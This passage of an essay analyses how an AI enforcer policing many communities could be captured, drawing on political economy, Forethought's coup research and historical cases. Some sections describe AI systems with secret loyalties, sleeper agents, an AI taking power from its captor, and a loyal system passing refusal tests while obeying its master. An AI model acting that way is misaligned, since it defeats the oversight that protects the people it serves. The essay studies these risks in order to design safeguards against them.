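An enforcer is captured when a person or group deliberately turns it to their own service, whereas values can drift without anyone intending it. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of how capture happens to ordinary regulators, argues that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, for example by getting the government to keep competitors out. Stigler's evidence included American limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, which tended to be stricter in states where trucks were a greater threat to the railways. Industries tend to get their way because each firm has a lot at stake, while each customer loses too little to bother with politics.

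The same imbalance would exist between communities. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and one could use a captured enforcer to take 1 unit of wealth a year from each of the others. It could profitably spend up to 999 units a year on capturing the enforcer, but no single victim would spend more than 1 unit a year to prevent this. The victims would do better to act together, if they could overcome the free-rider problem.

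Capturing an enforcer is also worth much more than capturing a regulator. The victims of a captured regulator may be able to appeal to a court, elect a new government or move abroad, but a captured enforcer could stop its victims from doing any of these, so the privileges it grants could last much longer. A privilege worth 10 a year is worth about 50 if it lasts five years, but about 500 if it lasts forever and its owner discounts the future by 2% a year. Even a peaceful community might then try to capture the enforcer for fear that a rival will do so first.

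### The possible captors

A single community could capture the enforcer without a coup by supplying most of its inspectors, hosting its headquarters and offering its officials comfortable jobs when they retire. The enforcer would still uphold the shared rules, but mostly against that community's rivals. Outsiders would struggle to prove the bias, since the rivals' violations might all be real.

An alliance of communities could capture the enforcer through its own procedures. If the communities elected its head, a majority could choose someone who had promised to treat the minority's religious schools as a form of coercion. Digital minds would make such elections easier to rig. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could create the most voters. Giving each community one vote wouldn't solve the problem, because a community could split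 itself into fifty. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the AIs' share of the vote, limiting how fast AIs may reproduce, or excluding AIs that only follow a particular human's orders. Someone would then have to count minds and judge their independence, and that office would also be a target for capture.

The enforcer's staff could also seize power for themselves. They already have the weapons, but human plotters have to trust their leader. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studies leaders who are tempted not to pay what they owe past supporters. Supporters are safer if they have a court or council where they would learn that the leader had cheated one of them and could respond together. A human who captured the enforcer might therefore have to allow accomplices at least a basic court or council of this kind.

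The people who build or operate the enforcer's AI may have the best opportunity to capture the enforcer, because they could act before it had any power and before anybody was watching for a coup. William MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that society is likely to hand more and more decisions to AI systems with wide discretion, and that a handful of companies currently decide how those systems will use it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that only a few people inside those companies are mainly responsible for the models' personalities.

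### Seizing power without many helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. Its central point is that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and AI could replace all of them. If soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, their general has to give up or find others, but he wouldn't have to if he had machines that obeyed only him.

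They describe three dangers. AI systems could be openly loyal to whoever heads an institution. For example, a government in a hurry might deploy robot soldiers that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Developers could also give systems secret loyalties that survive testing, and those systems could pass the loyalties on to the successors they help build. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

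The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons research. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, though a laboratory demonstration falls far short of showing that someone could build a secretly loyal army.

The danger would be greater with a single enforcer. Someone who seizes one country still faces the other countries' armies, but whoever captured the enforcer would immediately have more force than everyone else combined. A forum post presenting the report *AI-enabled coups* suggests that similar dynamics could let somebody take over the world. Building a single enforcer would make that easier by concentrating much of the necessary force in advance.

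Someone who captured the enforcer might lose control of it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use humans to control it. The AI could then take power for itself if its goals differed from the captor's. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but if one went ahead, the communities would be ruled by either the plotter or the AI.

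### Why a ruler can rob one group at a time

People have long managed to restrain rulers who were stronger than any single group of citizens. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, explains this using a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens, in which the ruler can rob either group unless both groups resist. Protecting rights is therefore a coordination problem, which is hard to solve because the groups don't have equal reasons to resist.

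Suppose an enforcer polices communities A and B, with payoffs invented for illustration. If it robs nobody, each community gets 10 and the enforcer gets 2. Robbing B transfers 4 from B to the enforcer. Resisting lowers a community's payoff by 1. If both communities resist, the robbery fails and the enforcer loses its position and its payoff of 2. The table lists the final payoffs for the enforcer, A and B, in that order, after an attempt to rob B.

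| | B gives in | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A gives in | 6, 10, 6 | 6, 10, 5 |
| A resists | 6, 9, 6 | 0, 9, 9 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it gives in. B knows this, so it gives in too, because resisting alone would leave it with 5 instead of 6. Both giving in is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither community could gain by changing its own choice. The enforcer can foresee this, so it takes the 4.

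The enforcer might take a bigger risk by robbing both communities at once. If it took 4 from each, both would have 6 if they gave in and 9 if they resisted together. Joint resistance would then be an equilibrium, but so would joint surrender, because a community that resisted alone would only make itself worse off. If the enforcer robs one community at a time, the two never have a shared reason to resist.

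A has more reason to help B if A might be the next victim. Suppose that after A abandons B, nobody ever resists again and the enforcer robs one of them at random every year. By abandoning B, A saves 1 now but loses an average of 2 a year from next year on. By the formula used earlier for the seizure of a valley, A should help if it values a benefit next year at least a third as much as the same benefit now. If A had only a 1% chance of being the victim each year, it would have to value next year's benefit at least 96% as much. Powerful communities that expect to be left alone therefore have less reason to protect weak ones.

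The enforcer can also bribe A by sharing the loot. If it passes on 1.5 of the 4, A loses 2.5 by helping B instead of 1. Even when each community is equally likely to be the next victim, helping is then in A's interest only if A values next year at least two thirds as much as this year. If A is confident that the enforcer will always rob B and always pay A, it has no selfish reason to help.

### What a clear rule adds

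Communities that want to help each other still have to agree on what counts as robbery. In the example, the enforcer gets 2 if it behaves and 6 if a robbery succeeds. If it considers only this year's payoff, it will behave when it thinks a robbery has more than a two-thirds chance of failing.

If the rule is vague, each community might have a 70% chance of recognising a breach. If these chances are independent, both recognise it only 49% of the time, so the enforcer gains from robbery. If a clearer rule raises each chance to 95%, both recognise it about 90% of the time, and the enforcer does better to leave them alone. The enforcer is as strong as before, but the communities are much more likely to act together.

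The rule must also be public, because each community has to know what the other will do. B gains from resisting only if it thinks A is more than 25% likely to join in. Even if B understands the rule, the rule is of little use to B if B suspects that A has never read it.

A larger group shouldn't depend on every member to resist. If ten communities each had a 95% chance of recognising a breach, all ten would recognise it only about 60% of the time, but at least seven would 99.9% of the time. A charter that called for resistance by any seven would be a much better deterrent than one that required all ten, provided that seven were strong enough.

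Weingast calls such limits on a ruler self-enforcing because officials have their own interest in respecting them. He applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. The Stuart kings had moved against one party, the Whigs, while the rival Tories largely stood by. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties cooperated to replace him. The Declaration of Rights then listed royal acts the parties considered illegal, which made it easier for them to agree on what counted as a breach in future.

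Experiments suggest that a long relationship isn't enough to produce this sort of cooperation. Cason and Mui (2014), in *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, found that repeating the game was far from enough to stop leaders from taking their subordinates' money, and that communication between the subordinates was critical. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, found that leaders took money and subordinates resisted at the same rates whether groups or individuals made each decision. That makes the results somewhat more relevant to communities, although the stakes in a laboratory are tiny.

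An enforcer like UniGov, which polices broadcasts between communities, could block or forge the messages they needed to organise resistance. The communities would need a channel it didn't control.

A public rule can also help the enforcer's staff refuse illegal orders. An officer who refuses alone may lose her job, but if everyone refuses, the order isn't carried out. Dragu and Polborn argue that widely known human rights laws give officials shared expectations about whether their colleagues will obey orders to commit abuses.

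But the communities don't want to weaken the enforcer so much that it can't stop an invader. Erturk, an economist, studies a similar problem among elites who need the state to discipline defectors but don't want it to abuse its power. A threat is more believable if it is easy for the state to carry out, and the elites can make it easier or harder by complying or refusing together. Communities could likewise open their roads and supply fuel when the enforcer marched against an invader, and close the roads when it marched against a peaceful monastery.

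### What if the enforcer doesn't need them?

This kind of restraint works only if the enforcer needs something that the communities can withhold. An enforcer with robot soldiers and its own factories and power stations might win even if everyone resisted. Suppose joint resistance in the example succeeds only half the time. Even with the clear rule, a robbery then fails only about 45% of the time, well below the two thirds needed to deter the enforcer. If joint resistance succeeds less than a quarter of the time, B does better by giving in, even when A is willing to help. An outsider might see peace and think the enforcer was popular, when people had given in only because resistance was hopeless.

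Accomplices lose their leverage too. Forethought points out that AI could eventually replace even the people who supported a coup. Community A, which accepted a share of B's wealth, could then no longer make the enforcer keep paying and might be its next victim. Anyone who understood this would have a selfish reason not to help a captor, but would have to refuse before the enforcer became self-sufficient.

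*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, raises a similar concern about ordinary states, even without a coup. As AI replaces human workers, states may come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on their citizens' labour. They would then have little reason to represent their citizens. Even if governments redistributed enough money to keep everyone fed, AI systems might make more and more of the economic decisions.

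Goldstein and Salib dispute this. They note that the argument draws on research about rentier states, such as the Gulf oil monarchies. In the economist Hazem Beblawi's account, a rentier state gets most of its income from abroad and needs only a small share of its people to collect it. A state that taxed AI companies at home would still need the owners' cooperation. If the owners refused to pay or threatened to stop production, the state would lose revenue, just as it does when workers strike.

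Redistribution could also give ordinary people a stake in AI, so that the state depended on many owners. If one private company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or take it over. Goldstein and Salib mention Norway, which has great oil wealth but still responds to its citizens because it needs their consent, and help from private companies, to extract the oil.

Goldstein and Salib's case for elections relies on selectorate theory, which explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A dictator who needs only a dozen generals can buy each of them a palace, but an elected leader who needs half the voters will find it cheaper to please them with public goods such as roads and education. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this would change in the far future. If the head of the enforcer had to win the votes of 500 communities, they would have a reason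 to provide security for all of them instead of favours for a few. If the enforcer's powers were separated, someone who captured the executive would also have to overcome the legislature and the courts.

This reply is convincing where elections and courts can still remove a leader. But a leader whose army obeys nobody else can stay in office after losing an election, so he doesn't need to please the voters. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that democracy might work very differently depending on who owned the AI. A self-sufficient enforcer most resembles the first possibility they list, a dominant AI system owned by the government. Such a system would have no private owners who could go on strike.

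They also suggest that leaders may have more to fear from citizens in future, because new technologies could put powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach. But a successful enforcer would have taken those weapons away. They further suggest that AI agents with goals of their own might bargain with leaders for a share of the wealth. That could restrain whoever leads the enforcer, but it would help the communities only if the AIs shared some of their goals.

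Kulveit and colleagues therefore seem more right about a single enforcer than about a democracy with many AI companies. The communities would have to deliberately keep the enforcer dependent on them, perhaps by renewing its budget every year and spreading its power supply and repair workshops across many territories. This dependence would also make the enforcer easier for an aggressive community to sabotage.

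de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, describe a similar trade-off in federations, where the power that lets the centre police its members also helps it to take over their affairs.

### Who guards the guardians?

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who studied how to design institutions, took up this question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He begins with the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that there was no point in guarding wives because nobody could trust the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the chain of guards never ends.

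Hurwicz's simplest solution is to have the guards watch each other in a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. This works if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest, but all three guards could agree to steal the treasure and share it.

The chance that all three guards are corrupt depends on how independent they are. If each has a separate 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are is 0.1%. It rises to 10% if they are copies of one AI system that has a 10% chance of having a hidden loyalty. Forethought recommends using several independent AI projects to develop military systems, and for the same reason an enforcer's inspectors should come from different developers.

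Hurwicz also believes there are people, whom he calls intervenors, whose own standards rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to influence others. He thinks they may be rare, but he doesn't think honesty always requires them. He describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that led to arrests and advanced those officials' careers. Finally, voters can act as guardians above all the others by removing officials who tolerate corruption.

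These remedies are much weaker at the top of a world order. Ambitious officials gain from exposing corruption only if someone else can reward them for it, and a captured enforcer would be more likely to arrest them. Elections may also fail, for a reason that Hurwicz's framework helps explain. He distinguishes the moves that a game's rules allow from all the moves that players can make. The rules may require the enforcer's head to leave after losing a vote, but the head can ignore the result. Voters are the final guardians only if ignoring them would be worse for the enforcer than obeying them.

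### Splitting the keys and lending the soldiers

Dividing control of the weapons is one way to make disobedience fail. Forethought proposes that no individual should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or require approval from several senior officials, and judges might have a veto.

Suppose seven people hold keys to the enforcer's weapons, and a set number of them must approve any attack. Each has an independent 10% chance of working for a captor who wants to launch an unjust attack, and an independent 10% chance of refusing to approve a justified one in a real emergency.

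| Approvals needed | Chance that the captor can attack | Chance that a justified attack is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

Requiring approval from four of the seven keyholders is far safer than letting any one of them act alone, and far more reliable than requiring all seven. But both advantages depend on the keyholders' independence, which a captor would try to undermine. If all seven relied on the same AI adviser, someone who controlled it could show each of them the same false evidence of an invasion. The captor might also bypass the keyholders if the weapons could physically work without the keys. Hurwicz gives examples of enforcement that works mechanically, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. A mechanical lock on the weapons would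 be better than a rule that officers must obtain signatures, but the communities would have to trust whoever built it.

Communities could also lend the enforcer soldiers and keep the right to recall them. If ten communities each have a strength of 10 and lend 4 of it, an enforcer with a permanent force of 10 has a total strength of 50.

If one community recalls its soldiers and invades a neighbour, it has 10 against the enforcer's 46. If the enforcer's staff attempt a coup and all the communities recall their soldiers, the staff have 10 against 100. The staff win only if at least five communities join them, which gives them 60 against 50.

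With numbers like these, the enforcer can be stronger than any invader without being stronger than everyone combined. This answers the paradox described at the start, but only where no community is too large. A community with a strength of 60 could recall the 4 it contributed, leaving the enforcer with 46, and then invade any other community unless a broader alliance stopped it.

Recall, like withdrawal from a coalition, is a credible threat only if a community could withstand the consequences of carrying it out. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the centre takes more from its members when leaving would harm them more, and takes more from some members than from others. The centre also keeps more of the gains if it created the federation than if the members did. This is a reason for communities to set up an enforcer themselves instead of accepting one that a company or state has already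 built.

Human soldiers can leave and go home, though their commander may try to stop them. Robots will go home only if they recognise the recall order and nobody has changed their software. Each community should therefore maintain the robots it lends to the enforcer and keep the codes that control them. But the enforcer would then have to work with incompatible equipment, and a community could secretly program its robots to attack the others.

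### What should be public?

A narrow mandate is the easiest safeguard to write down. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* suggests testing the sincerity of anyone who wants a new central agency to deal with an urgent threat by asking whether they would abolish an old one in exchange. The post blames Franklin Roosevelt for using the Great Depression as a pretext to exceed the limits on the American federal government. That is a partisan account of programmes that many voters wanted, but the example is useful because someone who captured the enforcer could also use an emergency to win it new powers with popular support.

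A mandate does little to restrain an enforcer that can rewrite it. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* presents work by Douglass North and Weingast, who argue that a rule has very different effects if a sovereign can readily revise it. Communities could reserve the power to amend the mandate, but officials could still stretch its wording, as in the earlier example of the rulings on locked gates.

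Even a fixed mandate doesn't reduce what the enforcer is able to do. An army authorised only to repel invaders can still march on a parliament. But a narrow mandate makes a breach easy for everyone to recognise, which the communities in Weingast's model need. If the enforcer had no authority in schools, the first soldier in a classroom would be a clear signal to resist. If it had a general duty to protect human welfare, it could justify the soldier's presence as a check on the children's wellbeing.

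Publishing an AI enforcer's instructions could help prevent its capture. Forethought wants developers to publish model specs, which describe how their systems should behave, though they might have to keep some details secret in military cases. If the published instructions required the enforcer to obey its chief above the law, the communities could object before arming it. They could also see whether it had orders to treat one of them differently.

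Published instructions can't reveal a loyalty that somebody trained into the system but left out of the document. Forethought therefore recommends giving independent auditors access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the code and a detailed history of its changes. Several people should review all the code, and separate teams should control different stages of development. These precautions are sensible, but the winning program in the Underhanded C Contest, described earlier, shows how harmless malicious code can look.

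Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, keep copies of the fingerprint in several safe places and regularly check the model against it. This would reveal whether somebody had replaced or altered the enforcer's model later. It wouldn't help if the original had a secret loyalty, because the fingerprint would only confirm that the model hadn't changed. To guard against that, the communities would need to be present while the enforcer was being built.

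Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. But some, such as the terms of a contract, need another party's agreement to change, and removing others would alarm people who could resist. Many potential captors may also be opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. Before anyone knows who will have that chance, even powerful people have a reason to support the safeguards. This is plausible while many actors are still strong, so communities have good reason to test the safeguards before handing over any weapons, since they might be unable to insist afterwards.

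### An AI that refuses

If AI makes coups easier by replacing people who might refuse to help, developers could build AI that also refuses. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes this approach. It says that people seizing power illegitimately have traditionally needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. In judging legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the people gaining power are using a fair process, remain accountable and are acting openly.

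There is a serious argument for building a purely obedient enforcer instead. On 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compares a wholly obedient AI to a hammer because it simply does what its user wants. An AI with no goals of its own has no bad goals that might lead it to take over, and if it schemes, its developers know that something has gone wrong. He isn't sure the argument works, because an AI might pick up goals during training anyway, and one trained to obey any order might take on other traits of people who do that. He prefers AI with some broad and uncontroversial social aims. A further problem is that a perfectly obedient enforcer protects the communities only as long as the right people are giving the orders.

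But the AI must judge when to refuse, and this is hardest in the cases that matter most. Suppose two candidates each claim to have won the election to lead the enforcer, and accuse each other of a coup. If the AI obeys neither, an invader may take advantage of the delay, but if it chooses one, it decides who rules. The communities could reduce this risk by naming a court in advance to decide disputed elections, though someone seeking to capture the enforcer might then try to control the court.

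A captor could also split a coup into requests that each look innocent. One team might ask for a list of vulnerable power stations, supposedly to protect them, another for a plan to move troops, and another for a legal opinion on emergency powers. Forethought notes that some misuse is visible only across many sessions, and recommends that developers keep records and review them for suspicious patterns.

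In a human army, some officers would probably obey an illegal order and others wouldn't, and each would have to guess what the rest would do. A thousand copies of one AI system might all refuse without having to coordinate, which would be a great improvement. But, like the identical judges described earlier, they might all be fooled by the same argument into obeying.

The people who train the system can train it to stop refusing illegal orders. Forethought suggests that developers avoid making versions without safeguards, or require several people's permission to use them. The communities could also test the enforcer themselves by sending it illegal orders at random to see whether it refused. These tests would be good at catching a system that had become too obedient in general, but a secretly loyal system could pass all of them by refusing the testers' orders and obeying only whoever it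 was loyal to.

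## How has enforced coexistence worked in practice?

Nobody has built an enforcer stronger than every community put together, but people have often tried to keep hostile communities at peace under a few shared rules. The princes of the Holy Roman Empire tried it with Catholics and Protestants, the European Union tries it with its member states, and foreign governments have tried it with three ethnic groups in Bosnia since 1995. These cases can't show whether an overwhelming enforcer would stay neutral, and none of them involved AI. They are better evidence about weaker enforcers, which have to rely on other people's soldiers, votes and money.

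| | Holy Roman Empire | European Union | Bosnia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main shared rules | Rulers keep their lands and churches, and dissenters may leave | Democracy, the rule of law and free movement | No war or secession, and refugees may go home |
| Enforcer | The emperor, using princes' armies, with France and Sweden as guarantors from 1648 | The other governments, the Commission and the Court of Justice | A foreign High Representative, backed by foreign governments and troops |
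| Who had protection | Rulers and two churches, later three | Citizens of every member state | Chiefly Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats |
| Main failure | Enforcers kept what they seized | One ally could block sanctions | Local leaders disobeyed, and the enforcer's backers disagreed |

### The Holy Roman Empire's religious peace

In the Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred territories in central Europe, princes, bishops and city councils governed under an elected emperor. After the Reformation divided them, they agreed on the Peace of Augsburg in 1555. It let each prince choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory and barred his neighbours from attacking him over the choice. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property, pay their dues and leave with their families. This was an early version of enforced pluralism, except that the ruler chose the community's religion and his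 subjects could only choose whether to stay.

The Peace of Augsburg (1555) protected few people besides rulers and members of the Catholic and Lutheran churches. Calvinists had no legal standing until 1648, and smaller sects such as the Anabaptists never gained any. A bishop who became Protestant had to give up the territory he ruled. Ferdinand, who negotiated for his brother the emperor, promised that some Protestant towns and knights under Catholic bishops could keep their faith, but the promise never became binding law.

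The emperor also had no army of his own that could enforce the rules everywhere. His main legal weapon was the imperial ban, which made offenders outlaws whom anyone could rob or kill. Enforcing a ban against a whole city required somebody to send troops, so to overcome the free-rider problem, the Empire let whoever carried out the ban charge the offender for the cost.

Enforcement in the Holy Roman Empire was not always neutral. Donauwörth, a small self-governing city on the Danube, was mostly Lutheran but had a Catholic minority and a monastery. In April 1606, a crowd attacked a Catholic procession there. Emperor Rudolf II ordered the city to protect its Catholics, and when it failed, he outlawed the city under an imperial ban. Under the Empire's rules, the Lutheran Duke of Württemberg should have enforced the ban, as the leading prince of the region. Rudolf instead gave the job to Duke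 Maximilian of Bavaria, a Catholic neighbour.

Maximilian's troops occupied Donauwörth in December 1607. He then presented a bill the city couldn't pay, kept the city as security and suppressed Lutheran worship. The 1648 peace left a later assembly to decide whether the city would be free, and Bavaria never gave it back, apart from a few years during a later war.

The charge against Donauwörth was genuine. Its Catholics needed protection, and an honest enforcer would have had to act. But Maximilian, who enforced the ban, had a reason to want the city guilty and its debt unpayable. In the Swiss village described earlier, the official who kept half of each fine had a similar incentive, but he couldn't keep the farm. Maximilian also profited from another ban in the 1620s, when he helped enforce it against the Protestant ruler of the Palatinate and received that ruler's title and much of his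 land.

Protestant rulers concluded that the Empire's institutions favored Catholics. In 1608, several of them walked out of the imperial assembly, the Diet, and formed a defensive Protestant Union. Maximilian founded the Catholic League the next year. The Thirty Years' War, which killed millions of people, began with a revolt in Bohemia in 1618. Donauwörth didn't cause the war, but it helped to ensure that both sides had an alliance ready.

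### Parity, vetoes and foreign guarantors

The Peace of Westphalia (1648) tried to stop Catholics and Protestants from using the Holy Roman Empire against each other. It recognised Calvinism and made the religious situation in 1624 the standard for most territories, so a ruler who converted could no longer make his subjects convert. Both sides also got equal representation on certain bodies, whatever their numbers. In a few mixed cities, such as Augsburg, they shared public offices equally.

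Catholics had a majority in the Diet and could have passed any religious policy. The peace therefore let the Diet split into a Catholic body and a Protestant body for religious questions. The two deliberated separately and each could veto any proposal, but someone still had to decide which questions were religious.

Frederick the Great of Prussia benefited from that uncertainty. In 1756 he invaded Saxony, a plain breach of the Empire's peace. The Diet voted to raise an army against him, and he defeated it the next year. When the emperor's court also moved towards putting Frederick under the ban, the Protestant body insisted in 1758 that its separate consent was necessary, and the ban never came. Saxony was Lutheran and formally chaired the Protestant body, so a safeguard meant to protect a religious minority had helped one Protestant state after it invaded another.

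The 1648 peace also made France and Sweden its guarantors. An injured party first had to seek a friendly settlement or a court ruling. If three years passed without a remedy, everyone who had joined the peace was supposed to help, by force if necessary. That was a long wait for a territory under occupation, but the guarantee gave France and Sweden a standing right to intervene against an emperor who broke the rules.

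Both guarantors had interests of their own. Each had gained territory in the peace they guaranteed, and in 1681 France seized the imperial city of Strasbourg. In 1757 both cited their role as guarantors when they joined the war against Prussia, from which they also hoped to profit. In 1803 France and Russia oversaw a reorganisation that abolished more than a hundred small territories and left only six self-governing imperial cities. Much of the land went to larger princes as compensation for what France had taken from them west of the Rhine, much as the partition of Poland had satisfied three large powers at the expense of a weaker one.

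Still, many tiny territories survived beside much stronger neighbours for a century and a half after 1648, and the Empire had no other religious war on the scale of the Thirty Years' War. The rules probably helped. Exhaustion and rivalry among the larger states must have helped too, though it's hard to say how much.

Protestant rulers could also enforce the rules without the emperor. In 1719 the Catholic ruler of the Palatinate took over the Calvinists' part of the main church in Heidelberg. Prussia and Hanover retaliated against Catholics in their own lands, partly by closing churches, and he gave it back in 1720. This coalition enforcement worked quickly, but it made hostages of Catholics who had played no part in the seizure.

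### What happened in Salzburg

Rulers could turn the right to leave into a duty, a weakness its drafters might not have noticed. The 1648 peace allowed rulers to order some dissenters out, but it gave those people at least three years to go. The archbishops who ruled Salzburg broke these rules in the 1680s, when they expelled Protestants from a mountain valley and kept many of the exiles' children to raise as Catholics.

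On 31 October 1731, Archbishop Leopold Anton von Firmian ordered his remaining Protestants to give up their faith or leave. He treated them as rebels and claimed that the three-year rule didn't apply to them. People without property had eight days to leave, and property owners had up to three months. The first groups left as winter began. More than 20,000 people eventually lost their homes, out of a population of probably not much more than 100,000.

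The Protestant states' protests won property owners some extra time but didn't stop the expulsion. The emperor, Charles VI, wanted Protestant support for his daughter's succession and had little to gain from a fight with an archbishop. The King of Prussia helped the exiles most by offering to settle them in Prussian Lithuania, where plague had killed much of the population some twenty years earlier. Most of them accepted and walked across Germany. Others went elsewhere, including 300 who sailed to the British colony of Georgia.

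The exiles got out and found a community that wanted them, roughly as a defender of exit would hope. But Prussia took them because it needed farmers. The shared rules did not oblige anyone to take them in, so a ruler with no empty land might have done nothing.

Enforced pluralism, as usually described, has the same gap, because it guarantees members the right to leave but not the right to stay. Nozick wants to filter out bad communities by letting people leave them, but a community that can expel its critics will seem to have satisfied members. An enforcer could require long notice and full payment for property when members are expelled, as the 1648 peace tried to do. It would then need to stop rulers from evading the requirement by calling dissenters criminals, as Firmian did.

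Charles VI himself used exile differently. From 1734 he deported Protestants from his Austrian lands to Transylvania, which he also ruled. They kept their religion but remained his subjects. They could not choose their destination, so this was a very limited form of exit. Charles was responsible for upholding the Empire's rules, and the Protestants he deported had no higher judge to appeal to inside the Empire.

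### Article 7 and the two accused governments

The European Union protects exit far better. Its citizens may live and work in any member state, so a Hungarian who dislikes the government at home can move to Austria. Its shared rules also reach much further into its members' affairs than a ban on conquest does. They require every member to respect democracy, human rights and the rule of law, which makes the EU closer to Kukathas's Union of Liberty than to his Federation.

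The European Union has no army to send against a member that breaks these rules. The penalty in its founding treaties is Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, a three-part procedure that can take away a government's vote in the Council, where national ministers pass laws.

| Decision | Who must agree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is a clear risk of a serious breach | Four fifths of the other governments (21 of 26) and the European Parliament | A formal warning, possibly with recommendations |
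| There is a serious and persistent breach | Every government except the accused one, and the European Parliament | Sanctions become possible |
| The member loses some of its rights | A qualified majority of the other governments | It may lose its vote |

Barring the accused from voting solves the problem of the offender's veto only if there is one offender. In December 2017 the European Commission, the Union's executive, began the procedure against Poland over laws that gave politicians more control of the courts. In September 2018 the European Parliament began it against Hungary, by 448 votes to 197, over many concerns, including the courts, the press and corruption. Hungary and Poland each promised to veto sanctions against the other.

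Some lawyers suggested trying the two states together and barring both from voting. But the treaty excludes only the member state in question, and the other governments never tested whether that phrase could cover two states. Excluding every accused member would also have invited the abuse mentioned earlier, in which a majority accuses its opponents to remove their votes.

Mutual shielding explains only part of the inaction. Poland and Hungary couldn't have blocked the first step, a formal warning, because that takes six of the other 26 governments. Yet ministers held repeated hearings and never voted on it. Each government had to keep dealing with Poland and Hungary on other business, and some may have worried about setting a precedent that could be used against them. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, because whoever started a confrontation would have suffered the backlash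 while everyone shared the benefit.

Poland's voters ended the stalemate over their country by denying the governing party a majority in October 2023, and the European Commission closed its case in May 2024. The election also deprived Hungary of its most important protector, but in January 2024 Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would never agree to punish a country for defending its sovereignty. His opposition alone was enough to make unanimity impossible again. By late 2026, the European Union had still never taken away a member's vote.

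### Withholding money instead

Withholding money proved easier. In December 2020 the European Union adopted a regulation that lets the Council suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law threaten the Union's budget. Suspension takes a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the governments (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the Union's people. The accused government may vote, but its vote is unlikely to change the outcome. A blocking minority normally needs at least four governments, and Poland and Hungary together had only about a tenth of the population.

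Hungary and Poland couldn't veto the regulation, so in November 2020 they vetoed the Union's seven-year budget and its pandemic recovery fund, worth about €1.8 trillion together. They gave way the next month in return for a promise that the Commission wouldn't use its new power to withhold funds until the Court of Justice had ruled on the regulation. The Court upheld it in February 2022, and the Commission began proceedings against Hungary in April, a few weeks after Viktor Orbán won another election there.

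In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's EU funding, down from the €7.5 billion the Commission had recommended. The reduction was part of a wider bargain in which Hungary dropped its objections to an €18 billion loan for Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. Other rules let the Commission hold back much larger sums, including most of Hungary's development funding and its share of the recovery fund.

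A year later, the Commission released €10.2 billion, saying that Hungary had reformed its courts enough. The next day, other leaders went into a summit wanting to open membership talks with Ukraine and fearing that Orbán would block them. Orbán left the room, and they agreed without him. The Commission denied making a trade, but the European Parliament doubted that Hungary had met the conditions and took the Commission to court. Even if the Commission was honest, the timing shows how much a member can gain from its vetoes on unrelated matters.

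The money gave both governments a reason to change. The Court of Justice also fined Poland €1 million a day from October 2021, later reduced to half that. When Poland didn't pay, the Commission deducted the fine from Poland's funding, without having to send soldiers or tax collectors into the country. This is about as close as the Union comes to automatic enforcement.

Threatening to withhold funds puts more pressure on a country that receives a lot of them than on a rich country that pays in more than it gets back. The 2020 regulation covers only breaches that threaten the budget, so it is easier to use against a government that lets officials steal subsidies than against one that mistreats an unpopular minority. A neutral rule can therefore burden some members much more than others, as in the example of the monastery and the tax.

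Poland raises another doubt about neutrality. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for the new Polish government to receive up to €137 billion. That government had published a plan to repair the courts, but it had passed few of the necessary laws, and the president, an ally of the previous government, could block them. The Commission could reasonably say that the new ministers had stopped the attacks on judges and begun to obey court rulings, but supporters of the old government could reasonably wonder whether the Commission would have accepted a plan from that government.

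Hungary still could not access about €18 billion of its money in 2025. It had also permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 because it missed a deadline for meeting the conditions. Opposition leader Péter Magyar promised to get the funds released, and his party defeated Orbán's in April 2026. He had to work quickly because countries had until the end of August 2026 to meet their targets for the recovery fund.

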